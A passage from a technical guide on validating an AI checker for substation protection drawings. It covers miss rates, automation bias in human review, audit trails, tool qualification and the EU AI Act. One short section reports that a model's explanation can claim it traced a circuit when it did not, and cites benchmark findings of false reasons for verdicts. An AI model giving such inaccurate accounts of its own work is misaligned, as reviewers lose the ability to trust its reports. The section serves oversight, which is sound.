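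None of these tests used drawings, and judging a text has little in common with tracing a ground wire. Litvak's planted errors are a closer match, because the systems had to find faults in long documents. Pooling the systems' findings raised the number of errors found from 71, for the best system alone, to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. But the 11 systems he ranked still missed seven errors in 100 between them, and they would have missed well under one in 100 if their misses had been independent.

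A second checker is often worth having, but the utility has to measure how many faults get past both. It can do this by running both checkers on the same seeded defects and counting the ones both miss. If 5 of 100 defects get past both, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, recommends remeasuring the correlation between systems' misses whenever a model is updated, because vendors train on overlapping data and choosing a different vendor is therefore weak evidence of independence.

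A model and a deterministic verifier might share fewer errors than two models. But if both work from the same circuit graph, any wire missed during extraction will be missing for both.

Decades ago, nuclear engineers faced the same question about people: whether one error makes another more likely. THERP, a method for estimating human error in power plants, defines five levels of dependence between one error and the next. The table applies THERP's formulas to two checks that each have a 10% miss rate.

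| Dependence | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Faults that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

In an example from a 1983 procedures guide for the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, an operator under stress has a 1.5% chance of misreading a graph. Adding a second operator whose errors are highly dependent on the first's lowers the chance of an uncorrected error only to 0.76%. If their errors were independent, it would be about 0.02%.

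THERP's five levels of dependence were educated guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that engineers have used the formulas for over four decades although nobody documented a basis for the values. From students operating a simulated reactor, they estimated dependence at 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, compared with THERP's 50% for "high". Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures. All eight pairs had at least one, which probably pushes the estimates up.

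### What human reviewers miss

Comparing an AI checker with human engineers is fairer than requiring it to be perfect, but only if someone has measured how many faults the engineers miss. For example, a checker that misses 5% of faults is imperfect but does better than an engineer who misses 15%.

Measurements of the miss rate are scarce for protection drawings. The FERC and NERC estimate of misoperations that commissioning should have prevented leaves out the faults that reviewers and testers caught, so it is not a miss rate. Even if reviewers and testers caught 99 of every 100 faults, the faults they missed could cause a large share of misoperations.

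Other fields give some reason to doubt that people catch nearly everything. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) put known faults into a software requirements document and had nine teams inspect it separately. The teams' detection rate was low, which confirmed the result of an earlier experiment.

The 1983 nuclear guide estimates that an operator going through a long checklist of indicators has a 0.3% chance of skipping a given item if they check and sign for one item at a time, and a 1% chance otherwise. It also assumes that operators use the checklist improperly half the time. Tracing a circuit over several sheets is harder than reading an indicator lamp, so drawing reviewers probably miss more. The figures are also rough. The 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, which Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC, warns that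 some of its error rates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

A utility can get better figures by giving its own reviewers the same seeded drawings as the checker, with the usual time and tools. Reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder, so mixing the drawings into ordinary work gives a more realistic result. The utility should then compare the lists of missed faults as well as the totals. Suppose the reviewers and the checker each miss 10 of 100 seeded faults. If they miss the same 10, the checker adds nothing. If the two lists have no faults in common, using both would catch all 100.

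An AI checker and an engineer with the same miss rate also aren't interchangeable, because they may miss different faults. If both miss 10% on average, the engineer's misses may be spread over many types of fault, while the checker may miss every missing neutral and catch everything else.

### Setting an acceptable rate

A miss rate alone does not show how much harm a checker could let through. The expected number of missed faults is the number of rule applications times the share with violations times the miss rate. In the example with 10,000 applications and 200 violations, a utility would need a miss rate of at most 0.5% to expect no more than one missed fault. To demonstrate that rate, the checker would have to catch all of 598 independent defects in a test.

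The acceptable miss rate depends on how serious the consequences of a missed fault are and whether a later check is likely to catch it. The targets below are illustrations, not industry standards.

| Defect on the drawing | Later check that could catch it | Possible limit on the miss rate | Defects needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated terminal number | The crew, if the wiring doesn't fit | 5% | 59 |
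| Swapped phases | Primary injection or measurement under load | 5% | 59 |
| Second ground | Test with the intended ground disconnected | 1% | 299 |
| Missing neutral | Single-phase injection, if the utility does it | 0.5% | 598 |

A utility that always injects current one phase at a time could accept a higher miss rate for the neutral than one that never does.

ReliabilityFirst's impact score for misoperations is a partial model for rating consequences. It combines the voltage class, the type of misoperation, its cause and the equipment involved. The highest score in 2024 was 0.94, for a failure to trip a generator connected at 345 kV. ReliabilityFirst wants the typical score below 0.6. A utility could score its circuits similarly before anything goes wrong. It should base the score on the equipment that the relay can trip, because the circuit voltage on the drawing can mislead. In NERC's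 retrofit case, the missing wires belonged to CTs at 13 kV breakers, but their absence put transformers at a 345 kV station out of service.

Some targets will require more test drawings than a utility has. For example, it may not have 598 independent drawings of CT circuits, and adding copies of the same few does not help. The utility can pool test drawings with others that use similar standards, or it can accept that its test cannot show the target is met and keep an engineer's review for that rule.

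### Repeating the test after a change

A test result applies only to the system as tested. A new model may read small symbols better but terminal numbers worse, and a new drafting template may contain a ground symbol that the extraction program has never processed.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| AI model, including an update under the same name | Every rule that depends on the model, and joint misses with any second checker |
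| Prompt | Every rule that uses the prompt |
| Rule or its program | Defects and compliant drawings for that rule, and for rules that share its code |
| CAD template or symbol library | Every rule, on drawings made with the new template |
| Extraction software or its tolerance | Every rule |

The utility should compare the old and new versions' results case by case. If both versions miss 6 of 300 defects, they may be missing different ones. Before putting the new version into use, the utility should explain why it misses any defect that the old version caught.

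A model's verdicts on the same drawing can vary between runs, so the utility should run the model several times on each test drawing and score the results according to how the model will be used. If each drawing will get one run in service, a defect that the model catches in two of three test runs counts as two-thirds of a find. Repeated runs don't increase the sample size, so three runs on 100 defects are still a sample of 100 defects.

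Test drawings become less reliable for measuring the miss rate with reuse, because each time the developer adjusts the system after a poor result, the system fits those drawings a little more closely. A utility can keep the old set to detect new failures and add unseen projects whenever it needs a fresh estimate of the miss rate.

### Rechecking passes and learning from the field

Once the checker is in use, having an engineer recheck a random sample of passes is a poor safeguard if false passes are rare. If 0.1% of passes are false, roughly the rate in the example, the engineer has to recheck about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. An engineer who overlooks one fault in ten would have to recheck about 3,300 for the same chance. A sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing no false passes.

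A small sample with no faults can be falsely reassuring. If an engineer rechecks 60 passes and finds no fault, the share of false passes could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. In a station where 2% of circuits break the rule, a program that passed every circuit would have a false-pass share of only 2%. Showing that the checker does better than such a program takes 149 rechecked passes without a fault.

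Seeded defects give much more information than random rechecking for the same effort, because each one tests whether the checker can find a violation. In the example, only one in 50 ordinary circuits contains a violation to find. Random rechecking can still turn up a type of fault that nobody thought to seed. The utility can also recheck passes where trouble is more likely, such as those on a new contractor's drawings, or where a miss would have serious consequences. It should keep these results separate, because they do not represent passes in general.

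Commissioning provides further evidence at no extra cost. When a test crew finds a wiring fault, someone should look up the drawing. If the drawing was correct, the mistake was made during wiring and the checker didn't miss it. If the drawing was faulty and the checker had passed it, the utility has found a false pass. It can then trace where the checker missed the fault, add the drawing to the test set and search other stations for the same pattern.

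The number of faults found at commissioning that the checker had passed also gives a rough estimate of its miss rate in service. Suppose commissioning catches half of the drawing faults that reach it and finds five such faults in a year. About ten faults probably got past the checker, and if it caught 190 in the same year, its miss rate was around 5%. This estimate depends on the assumption that commissioning catches half the faults. For missing neutrals, the share could be close to zero, so finding none in a year would be very weak evidence that the checker catches them.

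The feedback has to reach the people who maintain the checker, and utilities already have trouble with this step. All the participants in the FERC and NERC review wrote up lessons from commissioning, but some had no procedure for passing them on to the next project team. One participant handled this better by having employees fill in a standard form at the end of each project and requiring planners of similar projects to take the earlier lessons into account. ReliabilityFirst also reports that companies sometimes forget to update its misoperation records when they later find the root cause of an event. If the cause was a drawing error that the checker passed, it could remain on record as "unknown", and nobody would add the error to the test set.

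## Human review and the audit trail

An engineer who opens a drawing already marked "compliant" may read it less carefully than an unmarked one. This is an effect of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result and give too little weight to evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong report, or may overlook a fault because the checker didn't report it, and so pass a noncompliant drawing.

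### Experiments on missed faults

The closest experiments come from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. A cancer that the software fails to mark is equivalent to a false pass in a drawing check.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 practising film readers 60 cases with the computer's marks. Of the 30 cancer cases, the software had left nine unmarked and had marked eleven only in the wrong place. The readers did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers for comparison.

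In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from Britain's national screening programme read 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI had missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 normal cases.

| Study and type of case | Right without the machine | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
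| Alberdi and colleagues, cancer left unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, cancer marked in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, cancer marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Taib and colleagues, cancer the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues, normal case the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

Neither study fully isolates the machine's effect. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with marks also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, although that difference could be chance. The gap was much larger for unmarked cancers, and it remained (54% against 33%) after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible. In the newer study, readers called fewer cases suspicious in the second round even where the AI had flagged them, so part of the drop may come from a general reluctance to do so.

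Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the computer had not marked it. An engineer could likewise see a stray junction dot and dismiss it as harmless because the circuit passed the AI check.

Some readers also didn't notice that the software was missing far more cancers than in an earlier trial. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual share, and five found its marks more useful than before. A utility therefore can't count on its reviewers to notice when a checker gets worse.

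Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced readers chose the right category 80% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap reflects help from correct suggestions, but the study had no unaided readings to show how much.

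Experts may resist false alarms more easily than novices. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both with and without it.

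### How far the results carry over to drawings

Someone reading a mammogram judges faint shadows, often in less than a minute. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the study by Taib and colleagues, median reading times were 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. An engineer checking a drawing can take ten minutes and settle the question by tracing each wire with a highlighter. This should make it easier to catch a drawing that the AI has wrongly passed, provided that the engineer does trace the circuit.

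The experiments also contained many more machine errors than normal work would. Frequent errors give reviewers more chances to become suspicious, so reviewers might trust a checker even more if it were nearly always right.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect a smaller effect from automation bias. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not, but five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The studies in which experts did work resembling their real jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

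Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct answer to follow its wrong advice.

Training in AI doesn't remove the bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct advice. Specific warnings may work better. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the software's errors had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning with instructions reduced it.

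None of these studies tested drawing review, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but it could matter a great deal. Suppose a checker misses 5% of faults and an unaided engineer would catch 71% of those, the unaided figure from the British study. About 1.5% of all faults would get past both. If seeing the word "compliant" lowers the engineer's catch rate to 39%, about 3% would get past both. That is twice as many, but still fewer than an engineer who misses 10% of faults would let through working alone.

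### Arranging the review

One way to limit the bias is to have the engineer check the circuit before seeing the AI's result. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order on 20 students, who each searched 1,000 mammogram images in each of two conditions. They missed 29% of cancers when the computer's marks appeared with the image, and 21% when they had to answer first and then saw the marks.

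The improvement came from cases with a mark in the wrong place. When the computer had left a cancer unmarked, the case most like a false pass, searching first made no significant difference. Searching first also made the students less willing to accept correct marks, and misses on correctly marked cancers rose from 6% to 11%. Kunar cites eye-tracking evidence of another drawback: people search less of the image when they know a computer will check it afterwards.

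The software has to ensure that engineers check the drawing before they see its result. Alberdi and colleagues told readers to look at the films before the computer's output, and the readers still missed most of the cancers the computer had not marked. A drawing checker should therefore hide its result until the engineer has entered the number and locations of the grounds. If the engineer then reports a second ground that the checker did not, the finding should stay open until someone traces the connection and shows that the finding is wrong. This arrangement saves no review time, so it suits circuits where a missed fault would do the most harm.

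Reviewers have less work to do if the system shows each pass with its evidence, such as the coloured circuit and the list of its terminals. This matters because people check less when checking is hard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort.

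But evidence can also make a wrong result more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. On a drawing, the colouring leads the eye along the wires the program found, so a missed wire is easy to overlook. The display should also highlight every uncoloured line that touches or crosses the circuit, and prompt the engineer to account for each one.

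Blind rechecking removes the cue because a second engineer receives the drawing without the checker's result. The queue has to include failed and undetermined circuits as well as passes, or the engineer will know that everything in it has passed. It also needs enough faults to keep reviewers searching carefully. In laboratory searches that Kunar summarises, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in one in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. If 2 of 100 circuits in a queue are faulty, adding 10 seeded ones raises the share to about 11% and lets the utility measure how many faults the reviewer misses. Each recheck requires a full review of the circuit, so a utility can recheck only a sample.

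Reviewers need time reserved for undetermined circuits because people do not treat a missing answer as neutral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on patients who could have any combination of three conditions. In one group, the AI gave its opinion on some conditions and left the others to the clinician. On decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time without AI, 41% when it gave its wrong opinion and 42% when it withheld that opinion.

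Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the increase was only 2 percentage points, although this comparison was exploratory. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld opinion did not mean the patient was healthy, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way, or that the displayed conditions came to mind more easily. A grounding report with 39 passes and one undetermined circuit could have the same effect.

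It is less certain whether extra time would help. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not increase how often wrong advice led people to abandon right answers, but it did make the resulting errors larger. At a minimum, the software should not let anyone close an undetermined circuit by default. It should require the engineer to enter a ground count and the missing evidence, such as a sheet found later.

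These arrangements work best together. Engineers can review most passes alongside the evidence and recheck a sample blind. For circuits where an error would have the worst consequences, they can do a full check before seeing the AI's result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that radiologists also document their view before they see the AI's. A utility could use such records to see how often the AI's result changed an engineer's mind, and whether the change was right.

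### What to store for each check

An audit trail lets another person reconstruct a check without asking whoever ran it. It needs an entry for each rule applied to each circuit:

| Field | What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Number, sheet, revision and hash of every file loaded | Confirming which version the checker read |
| Extraction output | Circuit graph with positions, leftover shapes and software version | Finding a misread symbol; rerunning the rule |
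| Rule | Full text, program version, source edition and approver | Finding every result that a faulty rule produced |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, settings, full prompt and raw output | Finding results affected by a model change |
| Objects examined | Names and numbers, expected and found | Spotting a missing CT or an empty check |
| Witness | Path with sheet and position; for a pass, the whole circuit | Checking the result against the drawing |
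| Result | Pass, fail, undetermined or error, with the cause | Separating faults from gaps in the evidence |
| Reviewer | Name, role, time and what the screen showed | Knowing whether the review was blind |
| Decision and reason | Accepted, returned or overruled, and why | Questioning the decision later |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one line of the drawing changes the hash, even if the file name and revision letter stay the same. Saving an unchanged drawing again can also change the hash, so if two hashes differ, a reviewer has to compare the files. A hash cannot restore a lost file, so the utility has to keep the file too.

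Chen and Cheng add fields for severity and for assumptions about whether the rule applies, such as that a CT is in use. They would also keep the input values for each calculation and the history of overruled findings. Before a report goes out, their system compares it with the findings the engineer released, to catch any conclusion the software added while writing it.

Nobody should edit an entry after the review. A correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one, because an engineer investigating a fault needs to know what the reviewer saw at the time.

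### Two complete records

The first record below describes the invented circuit in which a stray dot on sheet 14 joins a cable shield's ground wire to the return wire. The second describes a compliant circuit at the same station. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Double-ground finding | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 2026-11-12-0417 | 2026-11-12-0431 |
| Drawing | E-214, sheet 12 rev. B (hash 7c1e…90af) and sheet 14 rev. C (hash b82d…4f13) | E-214, sheet 16 rev. B (hash 05fa…c7d2) and sheet 17 rev. A (hash e36b…118c) |
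| Extraction output | Graph G-3381, extractor 2.6; no leftover shapes or loose wire ends; 4 of 4 sheet references matched | Graph G-3395, extractor 2.6; no leftover shapes or loose wire ends; 4 of 4 sheet references matched |
| Rule | CT-GND-01: "Each CT secondary circuit has exactly one connection to station earth." Program version 3; utility standard PS-12, 2026 edition; approved by L. Haas | Same |
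| Model and prompt | Symbol reader, version of 14 October 2026; prompt 7; temperature 0; raw output stored as M-3381 | Same version, prompt and setting; raw output stored as M-3395 |
| Objects examined | CT-3A, 3B and 3C: 3 expected, 3 found, in one circuit with 20 terminals | CT-5A, 5B and 5C: 3 expected, 3 found, in one circuit with 20 terminals |
| Witness | Ground G1 (sheet 12, C4) to terminal TB2-4 (sheet 12, C4) to junction J31 (sheet 14, F7) to ground G2 (sheet 14, F8) | Ground G5 at TB5-4 (sheet 16, D3). Whole circuit: X1 and X2 on each CT; TB8-1 to TB8-4; TB5-1 to TB5-4; both ends of three inputs on relay R5; G5. Positions in G-3395 |
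| Counts | 2 grounds, with or without doubtful connections | 1 ground, with or without doubtful connections; 3 loops, as expected |
| Result | Fail: more than one ground | Pass |
| Reviewer | R. Osei, protection engineer, 12 November, 10:42; saw the result and the path | M. Lindqvist, protection engineer, 12 November, 14:05; entered "one ground, at TB5-4" before seeing the result |
| Decision and reason | Finding accepted, drawing returned. "Traced all three connections. The dot at F7 joins the shield ground to the return wire. Remove the dot." | Pass accepted. "Traced the circuit on both sheets. The shield ground at sheet 17, E2, crosses the return wire without a dot." |

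The reviewer's reasons cite details that another engineer can find on the sheet. A reason like "Looks fine" would have shown only that someone clicked the button. The pass record is longer because its evidence has to cover the whole circuit.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

A model can write "I traced the return wire from TB2-4 and found one ground" without having traced anything. The way it generates text does not require the explanation to match the calculation that produced the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it.

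*RTLReviewBench* found that models gave false reasons for some correct verdicts, and *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that a model's stated confidence had little relation to its written reasoning.

Reasoning written before a verdict can still affect it, as it did in *RTLReviewBench*. Even then, the text may omit some of the verdict's causes, including the one that mattered most.

An engineer can test a model's explanation by changing the drawing. If the explanation cites the dot at F7 as the reason for reporting a second ground, the engineer can remove the dot from a copy and run the check several times. If the model still reports a second ground each time, the dot was probably not the reason. If the model stops reporting it, the dot mattered, although the model may not have used it in the way the explanation described.

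The audit trail should store the explanation as a comment, separate from the witness. Anyone can follow the path from G1 to G2 on the sheet, so it is good evidence regardless of how the program or model found it.

### Replaying a run and reproducing it

To replay a run, someone loads the stored circuit graph and applies the stored version of the rule again. A deterministic verifier should return the same result years later if the utility has also kept the verifier and its software libraries. The replay shows that the result followed from the graph, but not that the graph was correct, so someone still has to compare the graph with the drawing.

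Reproducing a run means repeating every step from the drawing file onward, including those that use a model. This may be impossible with a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, because the provider may have withdrawn the version or changed it under the same name. Even an unchanged model can give different outputs between runs.

If the model gave the verdict directly, the utility can show the stored answer but cannot run the decision again. It could keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers to rule out unannounced changes to the model, but small rounding differences between processors could still alter a close verdict.

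If a new run gives a different result from the old one, either could be wrong, so the engineer should first compare the file hashes, then the two graphs. If the new graph contains a junction that the old one lacked, the engineer can check the drawing to see which graph is correct. If the graphs match, the cause is in the rule or the verifier. The new run should get its own record, since overwriting the old record would erase what the first reviewer relied on.

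### Searching back after a rule error

Suppose a crew is commissioning a circuit that the checker passed under version 3 of the grounding rule. The crew disconnects the intended ground and finds that the circuit still has a path to earth. The record shows that extraction found the second ground, but the list of terminals in the circuit stops at a removable link in the terminal block. Version 3 treated such links as open, but this one is closed in service.

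The utility stops accepting passes under version 3. An engineer then reads the code of the earlier versions and finds the same error in version 2. The search must therefore cover every pass under either version, whoever accepted it, and every "not applicable" result. In this example, it returns 2,140 circuits, all of which had passed.

A programmer corrects the rule, and the utility tests version 4 on its known drawings, with the new case added. The program then applies version 4 to the 2,140 stored graphs, without asking a model to read any drawing again:

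| Result under version 4 | Circuits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2,060 | A new record replaces the old pass |
| Fail | 46 | An engineer checks each path between two grounds |
| Undetermined | 34 | Someone finds out whether the link is open or closed in service |

Suppose the engineer confirms all 46 failures. Of these, 21 are on drawings that nobody has built from yet, so a drafter can correct them on paper. Another 19 are in circuits already in service, where a crew has to test the wiring. The other six are on old revisions, and someone has to check whether each fault is still in the current revision.

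The search finds only drawings that have a record. The utility should compare the results with its drawing index and check any drawing issued under versions 2 or 3 whose record is missing or incomplete. It also has to look for sheets that a drafter copied from one of the 46, because a copy may contain the fault under a different drawing number.

If extraction had caused the error, applying a corrected rule to the stored graphs would repeat it. The utility would have to find the drawings processed by the same extractor or model version and read the original files again. If an engineer had wrongly dismissed a correct finding, the utility would start by searching that engineer's decisions and any dismissals for which others gave similar reasons.

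A utility may need such a search long after the check. In NERC's transformer case, the need arose ten years after the wiring work. A utility should therefore keep the records for as long as the circuit is in service, even if the law lets it discard them sooner.

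## What standards, law and professional duty require

The EU's AI Act, NERC's reliability standards and state licensing laws bind the organisations and people they cover. Safety standards for software tools, IEEE reports and most official guidance on AI are voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them compulsory. None of these documents, binding or voluntary, was written for a program that checks substation drawings, so a utility has to work out how each applies.

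### How safety engineers classify checking tools

Safety engineers call the process of deciding how far to trust a tool "tool qualification". *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, describes the aim of qualification as keeping the risk from tool errors acceptably low, "either because the errors are few, or because they cannot impact safety".

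IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as an emergency shutdown. Part 3 covers software and sorts supporting tools into three classes. Slides by the certification company UL (2024) explain that a T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can become part of the program. A T2 tool helps to test or verify the design, and can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can become part of the program.

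By analogy, a drawing checker that only reports its findings is a T2 tool, a class defined by the possibility that the tool will miss a fault. If the checker also corrects the drawing, it can introduce faults and is closer to T3.

For a T2 tool, the standard requires documentation of what the tool does and how people may use it. The developers must also assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail, and guard against those failures. A T3 tool needs further evidence that it works as specified.

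Aviation standards go further and take into account what developers stop doing once they have the tool. DO-330, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. Its companion, DO-178C, assigns a level according to the tool's role and the harm a software failure could cause.

| Role of the tool | Failure could be catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor |
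|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and its results justify dropping some other check or safeguard | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, and the other checks remain | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same drawing checker could therefore need different amounts of evidence at two utilities. If engineers still review every drawing in full, the checker belongs in the last row. If the utility skips independent review of drawings that the checker passes, the checker moves up a row and needs stronger evidence for the most critical circuits. One company in the FERC and NERC review had dropped design validation because it had a quality check earlier in the process. Under the aviation approach, that earlier check would have needed more scrutiny for critical circuits.

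Neither standard binds a utility that checks drawings. According to the Estonian standards body EVS (2010), the software part of IEC 61508 applies to software that is part of a safety-related system or is used to develop one. It classifies development tools by their effects on executable code. A wiring diagram contains no executable code, so these classes don't fit a wiring checker, even if it seems to count as development software. Utilities also don't usually certify their relay schemes to IEC 61508.

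Both standards also assume that a tool's behaviour can be specified and tested against that specification. This suits a deterministic verifier, but not a model that gives different answers between runs or that its provider can change without renaming it.

*Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, separates AI that operates within a safety system from AI used only to develop one. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A large model that reads scanned drawings would probably be in the second class at best. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have begun work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

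### Whether the EU AI Act covers a drawing checker

The EU's AI Act is binding law and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. A drawing checker is not built into a product, so only Annex III could make it high-risk. Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply.

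The Act explains this phrase in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, safety components directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

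A drawing checker arguably falls within this wording. Checking a CT circuit's ground is quality control, but of a safety-related aspect, because the ground keeps dangerous voltage off wiring that people can touch. A false pass could leave a worker exposed to that voltage. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because classification depends on its intended purpose.

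The strongest argument against applying the law to a drawing checker is that the law covers "management and operation", while the checker is used before anyone builds the circuit. The checker's protection is also indirect, because a false pass can hurt someone only if a crew builds the error, the commissioning tests miss it, and someone touches the wiring or a fault occurs.

The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page mostly support this view. The closest to a drawing checker is an AI system that examines photographs of newly installed electricity meters and recommends corrections to a worker. The page places this system outside the high-risk category. It also excludes a system that warns a control room of likely outages, because the warning is only one precaution among several.

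Both comparisons have limits. The meter system gives recommendations to a person, whereas some utilities may want a checker to clear drawings without human review. Later checks are poor at catching some defects, such as a missing neutral at a utility that does no single-phase testing. Many drawings are for changes to stations already in operation, as in NERC's retrofit case, so the line between design and operation is less clear.

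The Commission's examples of systems that look for anomalies in grid data are also hard to reconcile. Such a system is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, so a utility could find support for either classification.

The examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission's volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

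Under the draft, a system would also be high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Member states had to identify these entities by 17 July 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The same checker could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small utility without that designation. A utility can require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents without telling the vendor about its designation.

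A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only improves the result of work a person has already completed. A checker that runs after an engineer's full review might qualify. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption will be of little use for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than support human work. A vendor that relies on the exemption still has to document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

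Under the current wording, a checker that only adds findings to an engineer's full review is probably not high-risk. A checker that clears grounding circuits by itself at a designated utility is much harder to classify, and keeping it out of the high-risk category would depend heavily on the argument that design is not "operation". The utility's decision about who may give a pass could affect its legal position as well as its miss rate.

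The deterministic part of a checker may not count as AI under the EU AI Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that applies such rules to a design database would probably be outside the Act, but adding a model to read the drawings would make the combined product an AI system.

### Duties and dates under the AI Act

| Date | What applies |
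|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duties on staff knowledge of AI, for all providers and users; amended in July 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including electricity supply; originally 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duty on staff knowledge already applies to any European utility that uses an AI checker, even if the checker is not high-risk. Since the July amendment, the utility must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, suited to their technical knowledge and how they use the system, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Teaching reviewers how a false pass arises would be a sensible measure.

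High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A checker built on a commercial model may soon lose this exemption, because replacing the model could count as a significant change. The Digital Omnibus does not set a threshold for what is significant.

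If a checker is high-risk under the EU AI Act, its provider's duties include risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The provider must state the checker's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no maximum miss rate. The provider must also design the checker so that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias. A utility that builds a checker for its own use is normally both the provider and the user, and has both sets of duties.

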